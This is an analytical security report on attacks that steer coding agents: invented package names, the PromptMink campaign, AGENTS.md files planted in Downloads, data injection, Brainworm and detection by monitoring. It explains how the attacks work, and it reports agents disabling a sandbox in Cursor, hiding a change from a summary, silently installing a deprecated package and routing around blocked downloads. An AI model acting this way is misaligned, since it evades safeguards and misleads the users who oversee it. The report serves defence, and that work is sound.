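Even before agents existed, many people installed packages without checking them. Bagmar and Saraf cite Tschacher, who in two weeks recorded 45,334 installations of packages with deliberately misspelt names. They also cite research finding that developers judge packages by reputation instead of reviewing the code. Tschacher counted only the installations that went ahead, so we can't tell from the count what share of people noticed the mistake in time.

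In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 people with technical backgrounds reviewed README files containing planted instructions, and none of them identified an instruction as suspicious in any of 45 reviews. But the researchers had asked them to judge how clear the files were, which is different from deciding whether to run a command in them. The group was also small. If one reader in ten would normally notice the instructions, all 15 would still miss them about a fifth of the time.

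*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence about people who use agents. It reports a survey of 203 developers, conducted in August and September 2026, about seven kinds of action for which an agent might request approval. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For any single kind, a minority said this, from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

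Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to examine requests less closely.

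These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. They also didn't ask how carefully the same people check commands they type themselves. Still, the three studies together suggest that the pause is a weak safeguard with or without an agent.

A weak safeguard can matter when an attacker targets many people. If one developer in a hundred reads the setup script and reports it, the other 99 may benefit from the warning. The campaign could last longer if all 100 leave the setup to agents that run the script unread.

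### Agents as checkers of packages

An agent can also notice things that a hurried person would miss. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of agent program and model on Python projects whose setup files contained traps. They asked each agent to install the project's requirements, without warning it about security. The agents caught obvious misspellings in essentially every run, doing better than the people in Tschacher's count.

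They did worse with plausible variants, such as "azurecore" for the genuine "azure-core". When the project's files specified an untrusted package source, almost all the combinations of model and agent program installed from it. The program mattered as well as the model. In one comparison, the same model caught an untrusted source in all 10 runs with one program, but in only 9 of 30 with another.

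Bagmar and Saraf could close most of this gap with a small conventional program that checks each package's name, source and version before installation. Fatigue and the rush to finish a build don't affect such a check, so it may be a better safeguard than the human pause it replaces. It would not have stopped 0DIN's setup script, which was part of the project and needed no suspicious package.

### Names that models invent

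The setup files in these tests specified which packages the agent should install. When a developer only describes a task, the model may choose the packages itself, and it sometimes names one that does not exist. Attackers exploit this through slopsquatting: they ask popular models many programming questions, collect the invented package names and publish hostile packages under them. They then wait for a model to suggest one to a developer or to an agent that will install it.

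An agent that learns from errors has some protection at first, because trying to install a nonexistent package fails and the agent can look for another. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

To measure how often current models invent names, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues. He put about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions to each of five models in April 2026 and later checked the packages they named against the live registries:

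| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest figure in the last column partly because it declined to answer, or gave no usable code, in 32% of cases. In 2024, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7%. Commercial models have therefore improved little since then, while DeepSeek's open model now performs about as well as they do. Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry, and such agents might do better. Companies have also released newer models since the test.

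All five models invented 104 names in common, so a single hostile package could reach customers of several AI companies, although the registries block some of these names. Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were in use about six months later. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also reserve such names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to publish malware.

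Models make up answers far more often when they have to recall something recent. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that six models, asked for the addresses of ten GitHub repositories published in 2025, named the wrong owner in 92.4% of cases, compared with 0.9% for repositories from before 2019. In 27% of the runs on recent repositories, the model gave an address that an attacker could have registered. The models probably did worse on the newer projects because these were rare or absent in their training data. If so, an agent that looks up the address would avoid most of these mistakes.

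Package names invented by models have already spread beyond the models' own answers. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found 237 GitHub repositories with instructions for agents to run react-codeshift, a package nobody had published. The name combines those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to a batch of model-written agent skills from October 2025, which other people copied.

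Eriksen registered the name himself in January 2026. After an initial burst from automated scanners, the empty package received one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents, though download counts alone don't show whether an agent or a person following the same file installed the package. He also concedes that most people would approve the installation if asked.

A test on real companies' machines provides clearer evidence that agents were involved. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a press report about researchers who examined files that companies publish to help AI agents use their websites. On 120 of 6,214 domains, these files pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of them and published harmless packages that reported back when they ran. The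 first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The reports listed the programs that had started each installation, including Claude and Codex. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that the people supervising agents don't question a vendor's documentation either.

Even a genuine package can be a bad choice if the model's knowledge is out of date. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside services. The agent seems to have recalled the old name from its training data in 98% of these sessions, and the user had asked for it in the rest. One agent read a package's deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. The researchers looked only at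 sessions involving abandoned servers, so the 98% does not measure how often agents choose badly.

Sceptics can fairly compare this to registering misspelt package names, which attackers have done for years. In both cases, the attacker publishes ordinary malicious code and waits for somebody to make a predictable mistake. Agents are a new source of such mistakes, and may install the package before the developer has seen its name.

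### PromptMink

Attackers can also try to make a model prefer a package that already exists. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. Over seven months from September 2025, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, mostly on npm. Pezo attributes this to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, based on the campaign's servers, targets and persistence.

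The attackers used two kinds of package. Bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but each listed a payload package as a dependency alongside many legitimate ones. Installing the bait also installed the payload, which stole passwords and other secrets. When npm removed one payload package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and made the bait depend on it. This let them replace a payload that scanners had caught while the bait packages kept their reputation.

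The payload needed no model to carry out the theft. Later versions added the attackers' SSH key to victims' machines and copied whole projects, and the attackers hid the code in compiled files to make it harder to detect. The agent's role was to choose the malicious package. Pezo suspects that agents were the real targets, because every package had a README full of praise for how well it worked, which might lead a model looking for a suitable tool to choose it.

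Pezo says the packages deceived agents more successfully than humans, but he presents only two cases of anyone using them. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that it needed a function in one of the bait packages. In February, the developers of a cryptocurrency trading agent added the same package in a change that named Claude Opus as co-author. The credit shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude or a person chose the package.

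Pezo accepts that the underlying problem is much the same as tricking human developers into using a malicious package. The difference he sees is that attackers can test the trick before they publish the package. An attacker can take the model his victims use, ask it to build a trading program, see which package it picks, and rewrite his README until it picks his, though he can't run such tests on the particular developer he hopes to deceive.

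Restoring the pause for human review might not have helped the developers of the trading agent. A reviewer would have seen a new dependency with a plausible name and found no theft in that package's own code, because the malicious code was in one of its dependencies.

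## A text file dropped by a website: AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents for businesses, described an attack that used a file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a malicious package, and Forever's software stopped the agent just before it did. The victim may only have visited a web page, whereas a developer who clones a repository or installs a package has at least chosen to bring someone else's files onto their machine.

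Websites can save files to the Downloads folder, but they can't normally run programs on a visitor's computer. The attack therefore directly tests the sceptics' unstated assumption that anyone who can steer an agent could also get code run without one. The assumption fails in Forever's demonstration. It's unclear whether it also fails in the customer's case, because nobody knows how the file got there.

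### The file on the customer's machine

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* begins with an alert about function-color, an npm package that other researchers had already found to be malicious. Blocking such a package is routine, but the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes.

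David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, explains that the attack was an instruction near the end of the file for OpenAI's Codex to add a tool server to its settings. A tool server is a small program that Codex starts when it opens, but this entry actually installed the package, using a part of macOS that Codex does not control. The settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in any folder would run the attacker's command again.

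David says the package belonged to a campaign that attacked Windows computers, but the file's instructions were for a Mac. The package might therefore have done little damage on the customer's machine, and whoever wrote the file may have been experimenting. Still, an agent outside a laboratory tried to follow the file.

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assumed the file came from a website. The customer could also have unpacked it from an archive, or malware already on the machine could have written it. If malware wrote it, the sceptics would be right that the agent gave the attacker no new access.

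NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex's working environment was being set up. The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. That is fair with regard to access, since the library was already running code, but the agent also helped hide the change.

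### From a web page to the agent

Forever tested whether a website could have supplied the file by building a page that saves an AGENTS.md file to Downloads when the visitor clicks away. The news site BleepingComputer tried the page and received a harmless version. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox show a notification but by default save such files without asking, while Brave asked for approval.

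The user must then start an agent in Downloads. Gal Weizman, one of Forever's researchers, told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, but Help Net Security reports that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.

Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, it has also read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). This lets an attacker reach users of both agents with one file name, although the same text may not work on both.

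A user can avoid the attack by starting agents outside Downloads, so Forever exaggerates when it tells security managers that nobody has to make a mistake for it to work. But people do seem to run agents there. About half of Forever's customers do so at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

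It is hard to estimate an individual developer's risk from these figures. The customers are companies, so a single employee could put a company in the affected half, and the 1,300 starts are hard to interpret without a total to compare them with. Forever also sells protection against this kind of attack, and Cornelißen points out that nobody has independently checked its numbers.

Agents may also visit the page themselves. Forever says that about a quarter of its customers' agent sessions open a real browser, often with nobody watching the screen. An agent could download the file during one task, and another session could load it later.

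### How often the agents complied

Forever reports three success rates, each for a different outcome:

| Agent | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | It ran the program specified in the planted file | Over 90% |
| Claude Code | It saved a settings change that sent its traffic to the researchers' server | About 50% |
| Claude Code | The researchers could run code within the same session | About 20% |

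To test Codex, the researchers used the file from the customer's machine. In most attempts they replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. They ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine. The 90% figure therefore mostly measures how often Codex could be led to run the harmless program, and a model might be more suspicious of a package publicly known to be malware.

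The attack's success depended partly on wording, as it did in AIShellJack. Codex refused a short request to install a package, but the 13 KB file succeeded, helped by its length and dull tone.

Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool and had to write a different attack. Their file presented the settings change as a way to connect through a company's internal gateway. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it often refuses one that looks wrong.

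When Claude Code did make the change, each request it sent to the researchers' server included the user's login token. The researchers could use that token to act as the user on Anthropic's service without running any code on the user's computer.

The researchers' server could also pose as Anthropic's model and send Claude Code commands to run. This would normally start the next time the user opened Claude Code in the same folder. In about a fifth of the tests it started immediately, because Claude Code launched a helper agent that used the new settings.

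### A program saved to the same folder

If the web page had saved an ordinary malicious program instead, the program would not have run until the user opened and approved it. macOS marks files that come from the internet, and its Gatekeeper feature asks the user for permission before a marked program runs.

Attackers can get around this check. Some users approve every prompt, and *clawhub supply chain attack* describes malware that removed the mark so that Gatekeeper didn't show one. But removing the mark requires running a command on the victim's machine, which a website's owner cannot do.

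Like a downloaded program, a planted text file takes effect only if the user does something. But someone who opens a downloaded program means to run it and is warned about it, while someone who opens Codex to tidy a folder may not know that the AGENTS.md file exists. The operating system doesn't warn him about the file, because a text file is not a program.

Gatekeeper probably wouldn't help at the next step either. Browsers mark the files they download, but command-line tools such as npm generally do not, so a package that Codex installs arrives without the mark.

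Similar attacks were possible before coding agents, although Forever says that nothing like this was. Some Windows installers used to load any library with the right name from the folder they started in, including one that a website had saved to Downloads. Software companies treated this as a flaw in the installer and fixed it. But an agent that loads an AGENTS.md file from its folder is working as its developers intended.

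### The package at the end of the chain

Sceptics can reply that the attack on Forever's customer still ended with a malicious package, function-color. The package was ordinary hostile code, and its publisher could have attacked anyone who installed it.

But the customer had not chosen function-color. Without an agent, the attacker would have needed him to open an unfamiliar file, read to a section near the end and follow its instructions. The person who wrote the file didn't need to have published any software, since anyone can name an existing malicious package in a text file. Schneier reports that agents at real companies have already installed packages because text on a website pointed to them.

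The attack on Claude Code is a fuller answer to the reply, because the researchers took over the account without a package, using only a text file and a server to receive the traffic. A website's owner can't change Claude Code's settings from a web page, so the agent lets him do something he couldn't do directly.

Forever had found an attack with fewer steps in Cursor, which has a built-in browser that its agent can read. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test page with a command for the agent hidden behind a button labelled "Start setup". The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the user could approve with one key. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so.

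The attacker again needed only a web page, though the command only opened a calculator and the attack did not work every time. Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. The test is still a better example of an agent adapting than AIShellJack's search for AWS credentials, because the sandbox would have stopped a fixed command.

### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever says there is "nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". In its view, an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a fraudulent page. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have answered the Downloads report publicly.

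The vendors' answers to related reports suggest how they might respond. OpenAI told NVIDIA that a compromised library was dangerous anyway, but that reasoning does not apply to a website with no code running on the machine. When Forever reported that local files could escape the built-in browsers of Claude Desktop and VS Code, Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the user had already trusted the project folder.

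Forever seems to dismiss the idea of a patch too easily. Browsers warn users about many fraudulent pages, even though their purpose is to display pages. An agent could similarly refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask first if the file has the mark that macOS puts on downloads. This would make attacks from a website much harder, though it would not catch every hostile file, since one in a cloned repository usually lacks the mark.

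For now, Forever advises users not to start agents in Downloads, and to read any instruction file they did not write themselves before an agent does. It also recommends checking the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers. Anyone who finds a planted file should assume the login token has leaked and replace it.

### Code that an agent merges unread

Refusing to load strangers' instruction files would not protect an agent whose job requires reading strangers' contributions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agent data injection, a kind of attack that contains no obvious instruction. The agent continues with its user's task but mistakes part of a stranger's text for information from a trusted source.

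The assumed attacker can post on a site such as GitHub but can't change the agent or the user's request. In one test, a developer asks an agent to fix an error by applying only the solution that a project's maintainer recommends. This is a sensible precaution, because anyone can comment on a public issue. A stranger then posts a comment that causes the model to treat the stranger's command as the maintainer's recommendation, and the agent runs it on the developer's machine.

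In the other test, a contributor opens a pull request with malicious code and a misleading description. The developer asks the agent to review the change and merge it if it is safe. The agent first reads the description, which makes it act as if it had already fetched the code and seen a harmless change. It then merges the real change without looking at it.

Both attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask for approval before they run a command, including the command that merges the code. But the agent also shows its reasons, which repeat the model's mistake, so the developer sees an apparently sound argument for approving. Choi and colleagues expect this to mislead many users. Developers could discover the attack by reading the change themselves, but they may not, because they asked the agent to review it for them.

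Choi and colleagues also measured how often six models misread data in this way. The attacks succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of tests with JSON, a common format for structured data, and in 33.3% to 100% of tests with data from web pages. These rates don't measure how often an agent would merge a malicious pull request.

Existing defences were much less effective against these attacks than against ordinary prompt injection. With the strongest defences in place, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests, but planted data succeeded in up to 50%. Many of those defences are designed to stop the model from treating data as an instruction, or to check whether its actions still fit the user's request. If the user asked the agent to review and merge a pull request, merging it passes that check.

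Choi and colleagues think sandboxing and tracking the source of each piece of data can work, but only with detailed rules about what each piece may influence. Removing suspicious characters from the text also helps, but it makes the agent much worse at its ordinary work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

The contributor in the second test wrote the hostile code, like the sceptics' malicious author, but writing it isn't enough to get it to the project's users. Anyone can propose code to a public project, and a maintainer normally has to accept it before it reaches users. The contributor gets past that decision by misleading the agent. Once the project publishes the code, he can attack its users with an ordinary embedded shell.

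## What security software sees: Brainworm and the process tree

An attacker who steers an agent with text may never put his own program on the victim's machine, so a file scanner has less to find. But some program still has to open any file he steals and send it somewhere, and monitoring software can record both steps. Some security researchers nevertheless conclude that existing security software is close to useless against such an attacker. Early measurements support a related claim, that agents make ordinary work look like an attack.

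### One theft, three ways to notice it

Suppose an attacker wants a developer's private SSH key. An install script can read the key file and send it to the attacker's server. A coding agent can do the same if it follows an instruction in a file it has loaded. Security software has three main ways to catch the theft.

Security software can scan files for known patterns, which can stop an attack before anything runs. The simplest pattern is the fingerprint of a file that researchers have already identified as malicious. A scanner can also look for suspicious combinations, such as code that reads a key file and then contacts a server.

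Security software can watch the process tree, the record of which program started which other program. Its rules flag combinations that ordinary work rarely produces. For example, a word processor has little reason to start a command shell, so the software may treat that as a sign of a malicious document.

Security software can also watch which files programs open and which servers they contact. Few programs need to read a private key, and even fewer need to contact an unknown server right after reading one.

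| Method | Install script steals the key | Agent steals the key on instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning files | Finds code that reads the key and contacts a server | Finds a paragraph of English |
| Process tree | Package manager starts a shell, which starts an upload tool | Agent starts a shell and an upload tool, as it often does |
| File and network access | Key opened, then a connection to an unfamiliar server | The same, among the agent's usual traffic |

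A scanner can still search the paragraph of English for the addresses of known malicious servers, because the attacker has to tell the agent where to send the key.

The process tree may show even less than the table suggests, because agents have built-in tools that work on files without starting another program. In *Commanding attention*, Griggs recorded Claude Code creating a harmless file this way on Linux. The log from his employer, the security company Red Canary, lists the agent's own process as the file's creator, with no shell in between.

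Network traffic is also harder to interpret. An agent constantly reads files and sends their contents to the company that runs its model, so a connection just after it opens a file is normal. The attacker still has to send the key to himself, but he can do that through a service developers already use. The Nx malware's connections to GitHub stood out in Kurmi's test because they came from a package installation, but they would be unremarkable coming from a coding agent.

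### Malware written in English

In March 2026, the security company Origin demonstrated malware that consists entirely of instructions to an agent. In *Brainworm*, Turner (2026) describes how he put them in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's instruction file. In small trials, such a file made agents greet the user with a set phrase and check whether Google was online. He then used one to bring the machine under remote control.

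The file instructed the agent, in prose, to register with a server, signal repeatedly that it was still there, fetch tasks, carry them out and return the results. Turner points out that conventional malware commonly uses the same routine. Malware authors write the routine as a program, whereas Claude Code read the description and performed each step with its own tools. The instructions were to use only one-line commands and never save a script to disk. They also described the server as part of a network for speeding up software development.

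Claude Code ran the tasks in the background, so the user could keep working in the same session. From the server, Turner asked for the machine's name and then for a survey of the local network, and the agent sent back its findings.

Turner wanted to show only how such malware could stay on a machine and receive commands, so the demonstration began with the file already in place. An attacker would need a way to put the file there, such as a cloned repository. Claude Code loads a project's file only after the user has trusted the project.

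Turner concludes that "most of the existing defensive stack is irrelevant" to such attacks. He argues that scanners and endpoint monitoring are designed on the assumption that malware executes code on the machine, while Brainworm redirects the reasoning of a legitimate program whose actions look the same as usual. He reports no test of this argument against any security product.

The argument is strongest for scanning. Origin has published Brainworm's text, so a scanner could recognise exact copies, but an attacker can reword a paragraph more easily than rewrite a program.

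It is much weaker for monitoring. Brainworm brought no program of its own, but the agent still ran commands on the machine. Surveying a network means contacting the devices on it, even when a written instruction started the survey instead of a script. The agent also reported repeatedly to an unfamiliar server, using messaging software that coding agents have little reason to use. A monitor could detect this traffic without interpreting the instructions behind it.

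Turner calls Brainworm "loud, visible" and says Claude's safeguards caught it in some contexts. He found a way to hide it from the user's screen and expects later attackers to conceal the commands better too. But software that logs processes and connections would still record activity hidden from the user.

Another security company, xorlab, drew the opposite conclusion from its own demonstration, Yutani Loop. It says defenders can still detect the actions of malware directed by a model, such as starting processes and opening network connections. Yutani Loop was malware that prompted a model, so a scanner would have had more to examine than with Brainworm, but xorlab's point about actions applies to both.

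The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Monitoring software can record everything an agent does without showing an analyst whether any of it was an attack.

### When an odd process tree becomes ordinary

Koifman, who writes as Koifsec, argues in *Detection Engineering in the Era of Semantic Malware* that agents start so many ordinary tools that an unusual process tree is no longer a warning sign. This could be true even if the monitoring software missed nothing. This Week in 4n6 (2026), a weekly guide to forensic research, listed the article in July 2026.

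Sysdig, a security software company, recorded a session in which a coding agent requested an action and read the result five times in 10 seconds. The developer saw one answer, while the operating system recorded 64 program starts, several outgoing connections and a process tree several levels deep.

Suppose that in one month an attack on one of a company's 1,000 developer machines triggers a certain rule. If ordinary work triggers the same rule on one other machine, half the alerts are real. If agents raise false alerts to 49, only one alert in 50 is real. The rule catches the attack in both cases, but in the second an analyst has 50 machines to investigate and may start closing alerts unread.

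Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* provides the best evidence that agents do cause such alerts. It examines a week of alerts from the company's Windows customers in June 2026, limited to those caused by programs that coding agents had started. By number of machines, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity and rules about suspicious ways of running code for 28.8%. Among the rules that record activity without blocking it, the largest groups concerned evading detection (38.5%) and communicating with an attacker's server (34.0%).

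Much of the credential activity had an innocent explanation. The rule that blocked the most prohibits decrypting passwords and other secrets stored by a browser. A popular set of agent skills does this when it automates a browser. Sophos considers the example it examined almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was correct.

In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows certificate tool that attackers also use for downloads, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations over ten minutes, then switched to another Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Sophos says that changing methods after a failure used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

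These figures support Koifman's premise more than his conclusion. They show which rules agents trigger, but Sophos does not say how many machines were running agents or how many alerts the same rules normally produce, so we can't calculate how much less informative an alert has become. Sophos describes the week's data as a first look and says the shift is "not large yet".

Sophos also reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its analysts had labelled as involving AI. Of these, 34 were hostile uses of AI, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered alerts, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally. Harmless agents therefore already take up investigators' time. The figures don't measure how likely an alert about a coding agent is to be real, because the hostile cases included other uses of AI, such as writing malware.

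### A tunnel with two explanations

The security company Elastic describes one of these investigations. In July 2026, its software raised alerts on a Mac whose user had been running Claude Code with options that bypass approval. Commands run under Claude Code had logged in to a web address on a free tunnel service and retrieved figures on spending. They then opened another tunnel, which made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and set up background jobs, one of which ran every minute, to keep the connection alive.

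This looks much like the attack through the poisoned Claude Code extension. But a developer might have asked an agent to do the same thing so he could reach his own dashboard remotely. Elastic could not rule out either explanation and advises analysts in this position to record both.

Other signs were just as ambiguous. One command printed Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store. This is the documented way Claude Code reads its own token, but a command that prints a login token would normally be alarming.

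Elastic's rules flagged the tunnels and the background jobs, but no single rule covered the whole sequence, so analysts had to piece it together from several alerts. Even then, they didn't know what the user had asked the agent to do, which would have settled the matter.

### Attackers were already using the machine's own tools

Sceptics can point out that process trees were unreliable before coding agents existed, because attackers were already "living off the land", or using legitimate tools already on the machine. Windows includes many tools, signed by Microsoft, that can download a file or run a script. Scanners find no malware in them, and lists of approved programs normally allow them.

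Attackers can also use these tools to disguise the process tree. A security rule might flag a word processor that starts PowerShell, a Windows command shell. Blue Team Cool Team's *LOLBins*, an anonymous guide for defenders, explains that attackers get around such a rule by having a trusted part of Windows start PowerShell instead.

Defenders responded with rules about how a tool is used, because blocking the tool itself would disrupt legitimate work. For example, a certificate tool that downloads an installer is suspicious no matter which program started it. Such rules stopped Codex's downloads, so they still work when an agent issues the command.

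Detection rules may not keep working as well. One Sophos rule, more than five years old, detects a style of formatting that attackers use to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents have begun to format harmless commands similarly, and Sophos has already adjusted the rule to reduce false alarms. Each such adjustment could let through an attacker who writes commands the way an agent does.

A coding agent can be one of the legitimate tools that an attacker finds on the machine, as McCarty observed of the Nx malware. Agents are harder to monitor than older tools for two reasons. Monitoring software can record the command given to a download tool, which usually reveals what the tool will do, but the command that starts an agent may reveal very little because the instructions can come later from a file or web page. Rules against suspicious behavior are also harder to apply to agents. Developers seldom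 download installers with a certificate tool, so a rule against it causes few false alarms, but a rule against agents opening shells and editing files would cause many because many developers use them for this all day. Agents have therefore made an existing weakness worse, though nobody in these accounts has measured by how much.

### What defenders can still use

Griggs is more optimistic than Turner or Koifman. He writes that terminal agents are "nothing special" in the records monitoring software collects. He recommends the usual methods: tracing each event back through the programs that led to it, watching folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials, and checking network connections.

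He tested the tracing by having Claude Code create harmless files in three ways. When it used its built-in tool, the record led directly to Claude Code. When it used a tool server on the same machine, he could trace the file back through the server to Claude Code. When the server was on another machine, the first machine recorded only an outgoing connection, so a company that relied on somebody else's server would not see what happened there.

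Griggs showed that defenders can often attribute an action to an agent, but he did not test whether they can tell theft from ordinary work. He also warns that the same request may lead to very different sequences of programs on machines with different tools installed, so a rule that works in one company may fail in another.

Sensitive files are probably the best thing to monitor, because there are fewer harmless reasons to open them. In another of Elastic's cases, a Cursor session tried to copy decrypted secrets from a Mac's password store, and the security software blocked it without having to determine whether the user, the model or an attacker was responsible.

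The option to skip approvals is another clue, since it often appears in the command that starts the agent. Sophos found it in a session where Claude closed a user's browsers, ran a script that read the browsers' stored data and listed the credentials saved in Windows. The option is weak evidence on its own, because developers use it to save time. It is much stronger evidence when a package manager starts an agent with approvals off, as happened in the Nx attack, because installing a package rarely requires a coding agent.

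The process tree therefore remains useful when malware calls an agent. It is far less useful when a developer starts the agent and the agent then reads hostile text, because the tree begins as it does in normal use.

Security companies already sell rules based on this kind of ancestry. Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* describes one that raises a medium-severity alert when an AI tool starts a compiler to produce a program. Another rule looks for shells and download tools started by OpenClaw, the agent that the tampered Cline release installed. Detection.FYI's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* labels its copy of that rule "Noise: High", meaning that users should expect many false alarms.

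Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* suggests that companies that have approved OpenClaw adjust the rule for particular commands or add exceptions. An exception for everything the agent does would be a mistake, because it would also cover commands from an attacker who steers the agent. Elastic's account of the July case likewise warns against dismissing tunnels and background jobs just because Claude or Cursor started them.

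Conventional scanning also caught the Nx packages, which used agents but contained plenty of ordinary malicious code. Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* that when a model had helped to write a program, watching its behaviour worked better than scanning its files. This favours monitoring in general, but malware written by a model is still a program, so the result does not show how well monitoring recognises an agent that is following hostile text.

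A direct test would run the same theft on identical machines with the same commercial monitoring product, once as a script and once as an instruction to an agent. Turner, Griggs and Sophos did not run such a test. In Kurmi's test of the Nx malware, the flagged connections came from the malware's fixed code. A direct test would also need machines on which agents were doing ordinary work, because a product that flags every theft is of limited use if it also flags ordinary work on most days.

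### Checking the text and the command

An agent can also leave evidence that a script does not. According to Griggs, Claude Code and Gemini CLI store users' prompts in a file on the machine. He suggests comparing what the user typed with what the model received, since a difference could show that somebody had hijacked the agent. If a user typed only a greeting and the agent then surveyed the network, the instruction must have come from somewhere else. A record like this might have resolved Elastic's July case.

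The sample log entries that Griggs shows contain what the user typed and would not identify the hostile file. An agent with the user's permissions could also alter or delete these logs, so a company would need to copy them elsewhere promptly.

Defenders could instead examine instruction files before an agent loads them. Turner thinks this is infeasible because rules for natural language can't do much more than match simple phrases. He also argues that knowing which program changed the file doesn't help much, since an AI assistant might have edited it for the user or for an attacker. Google Cloud is more hopeful. It says defenders need to analyse what the instructions mean, and it offers a service called VirusTotal Code Insight to do this.

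Analysing meaning should catch rewordings that a phrase list would miss. It would still struggle with text as ordinary as Friendly Fire's README.

Researchers at CHAINS, a project at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, inspect the agent's command instead. Just before the command runs, their check parses it using the shell's grammar and blocks dangerous patterns, such as downloading a script and running it immediately. A conventional program makes the decision, so it cannot follow instructions in hostile text to make an exception.

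The agent might still find another way to do the same thing, as Codex tried to when Sophos blocked its downloads. A check on the command alone would probably also have allowed the harmless-looking setup step in 0DIN's repository.

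## What a trust prompt permits: project hooks and rejected bug reports

In 2026, malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud planted two hooks side by side. A hook is a command in a project's configuration that an editor or agent runs automatically at a set moment. One ran when a developer opened the project folder in an editor, and the other when Claude Code started a session. Both were embedded shells, and neither required the attacker to deceive a model.

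A trust prompt should block such commands until the developer declares the folder trusted. Several vendors consider anything the project does after that outside their responsibility, and have rejected bug reports for this reason. Their reasoning is sound for a project's code if the developer has trusted its authors, but much weaker for the text an agent reads. Current prompts give users little idea that they are trusting that text too.

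### One hook for the editor, one for the agent

VS Code has long let a project define a task that starts when somebody opens the folder. Claude Code reads its hooks from a settings file inside the project. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* advises teams to commit this file to the repository so that everyone who clones it gets the same hooks and permissions. If an attacker's hook ends up in the committed file, they get that hook too.

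The second hook gives the attacker no new power, because anyone who can write one of these files can usually write the other. But it reaches more victims. Some developers work in a terminal and never open the folder in an editor, and some never build the project, so its build script doesn't run. Claude Code adds another point at which the attacker's command can start.

Sceptics can easily accept this, since any program that runs commands from a project's settings adds such a moment, whether or not it uses a model. A hook is also easy to check for, because its command is in a known file before anything runs.

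### What trusting a folder allows

Microsoft added its trust prompt to VS Code in 2021, before coding agents existed, and explained it entirely in terms of code execution. According to Microsoft's July 2021 blog post *Workspace Trust*, a developer who does not trust a project's author is telling the editor not to execute any code. Users were already complaining that the large dialog kept appearing for every new folder.

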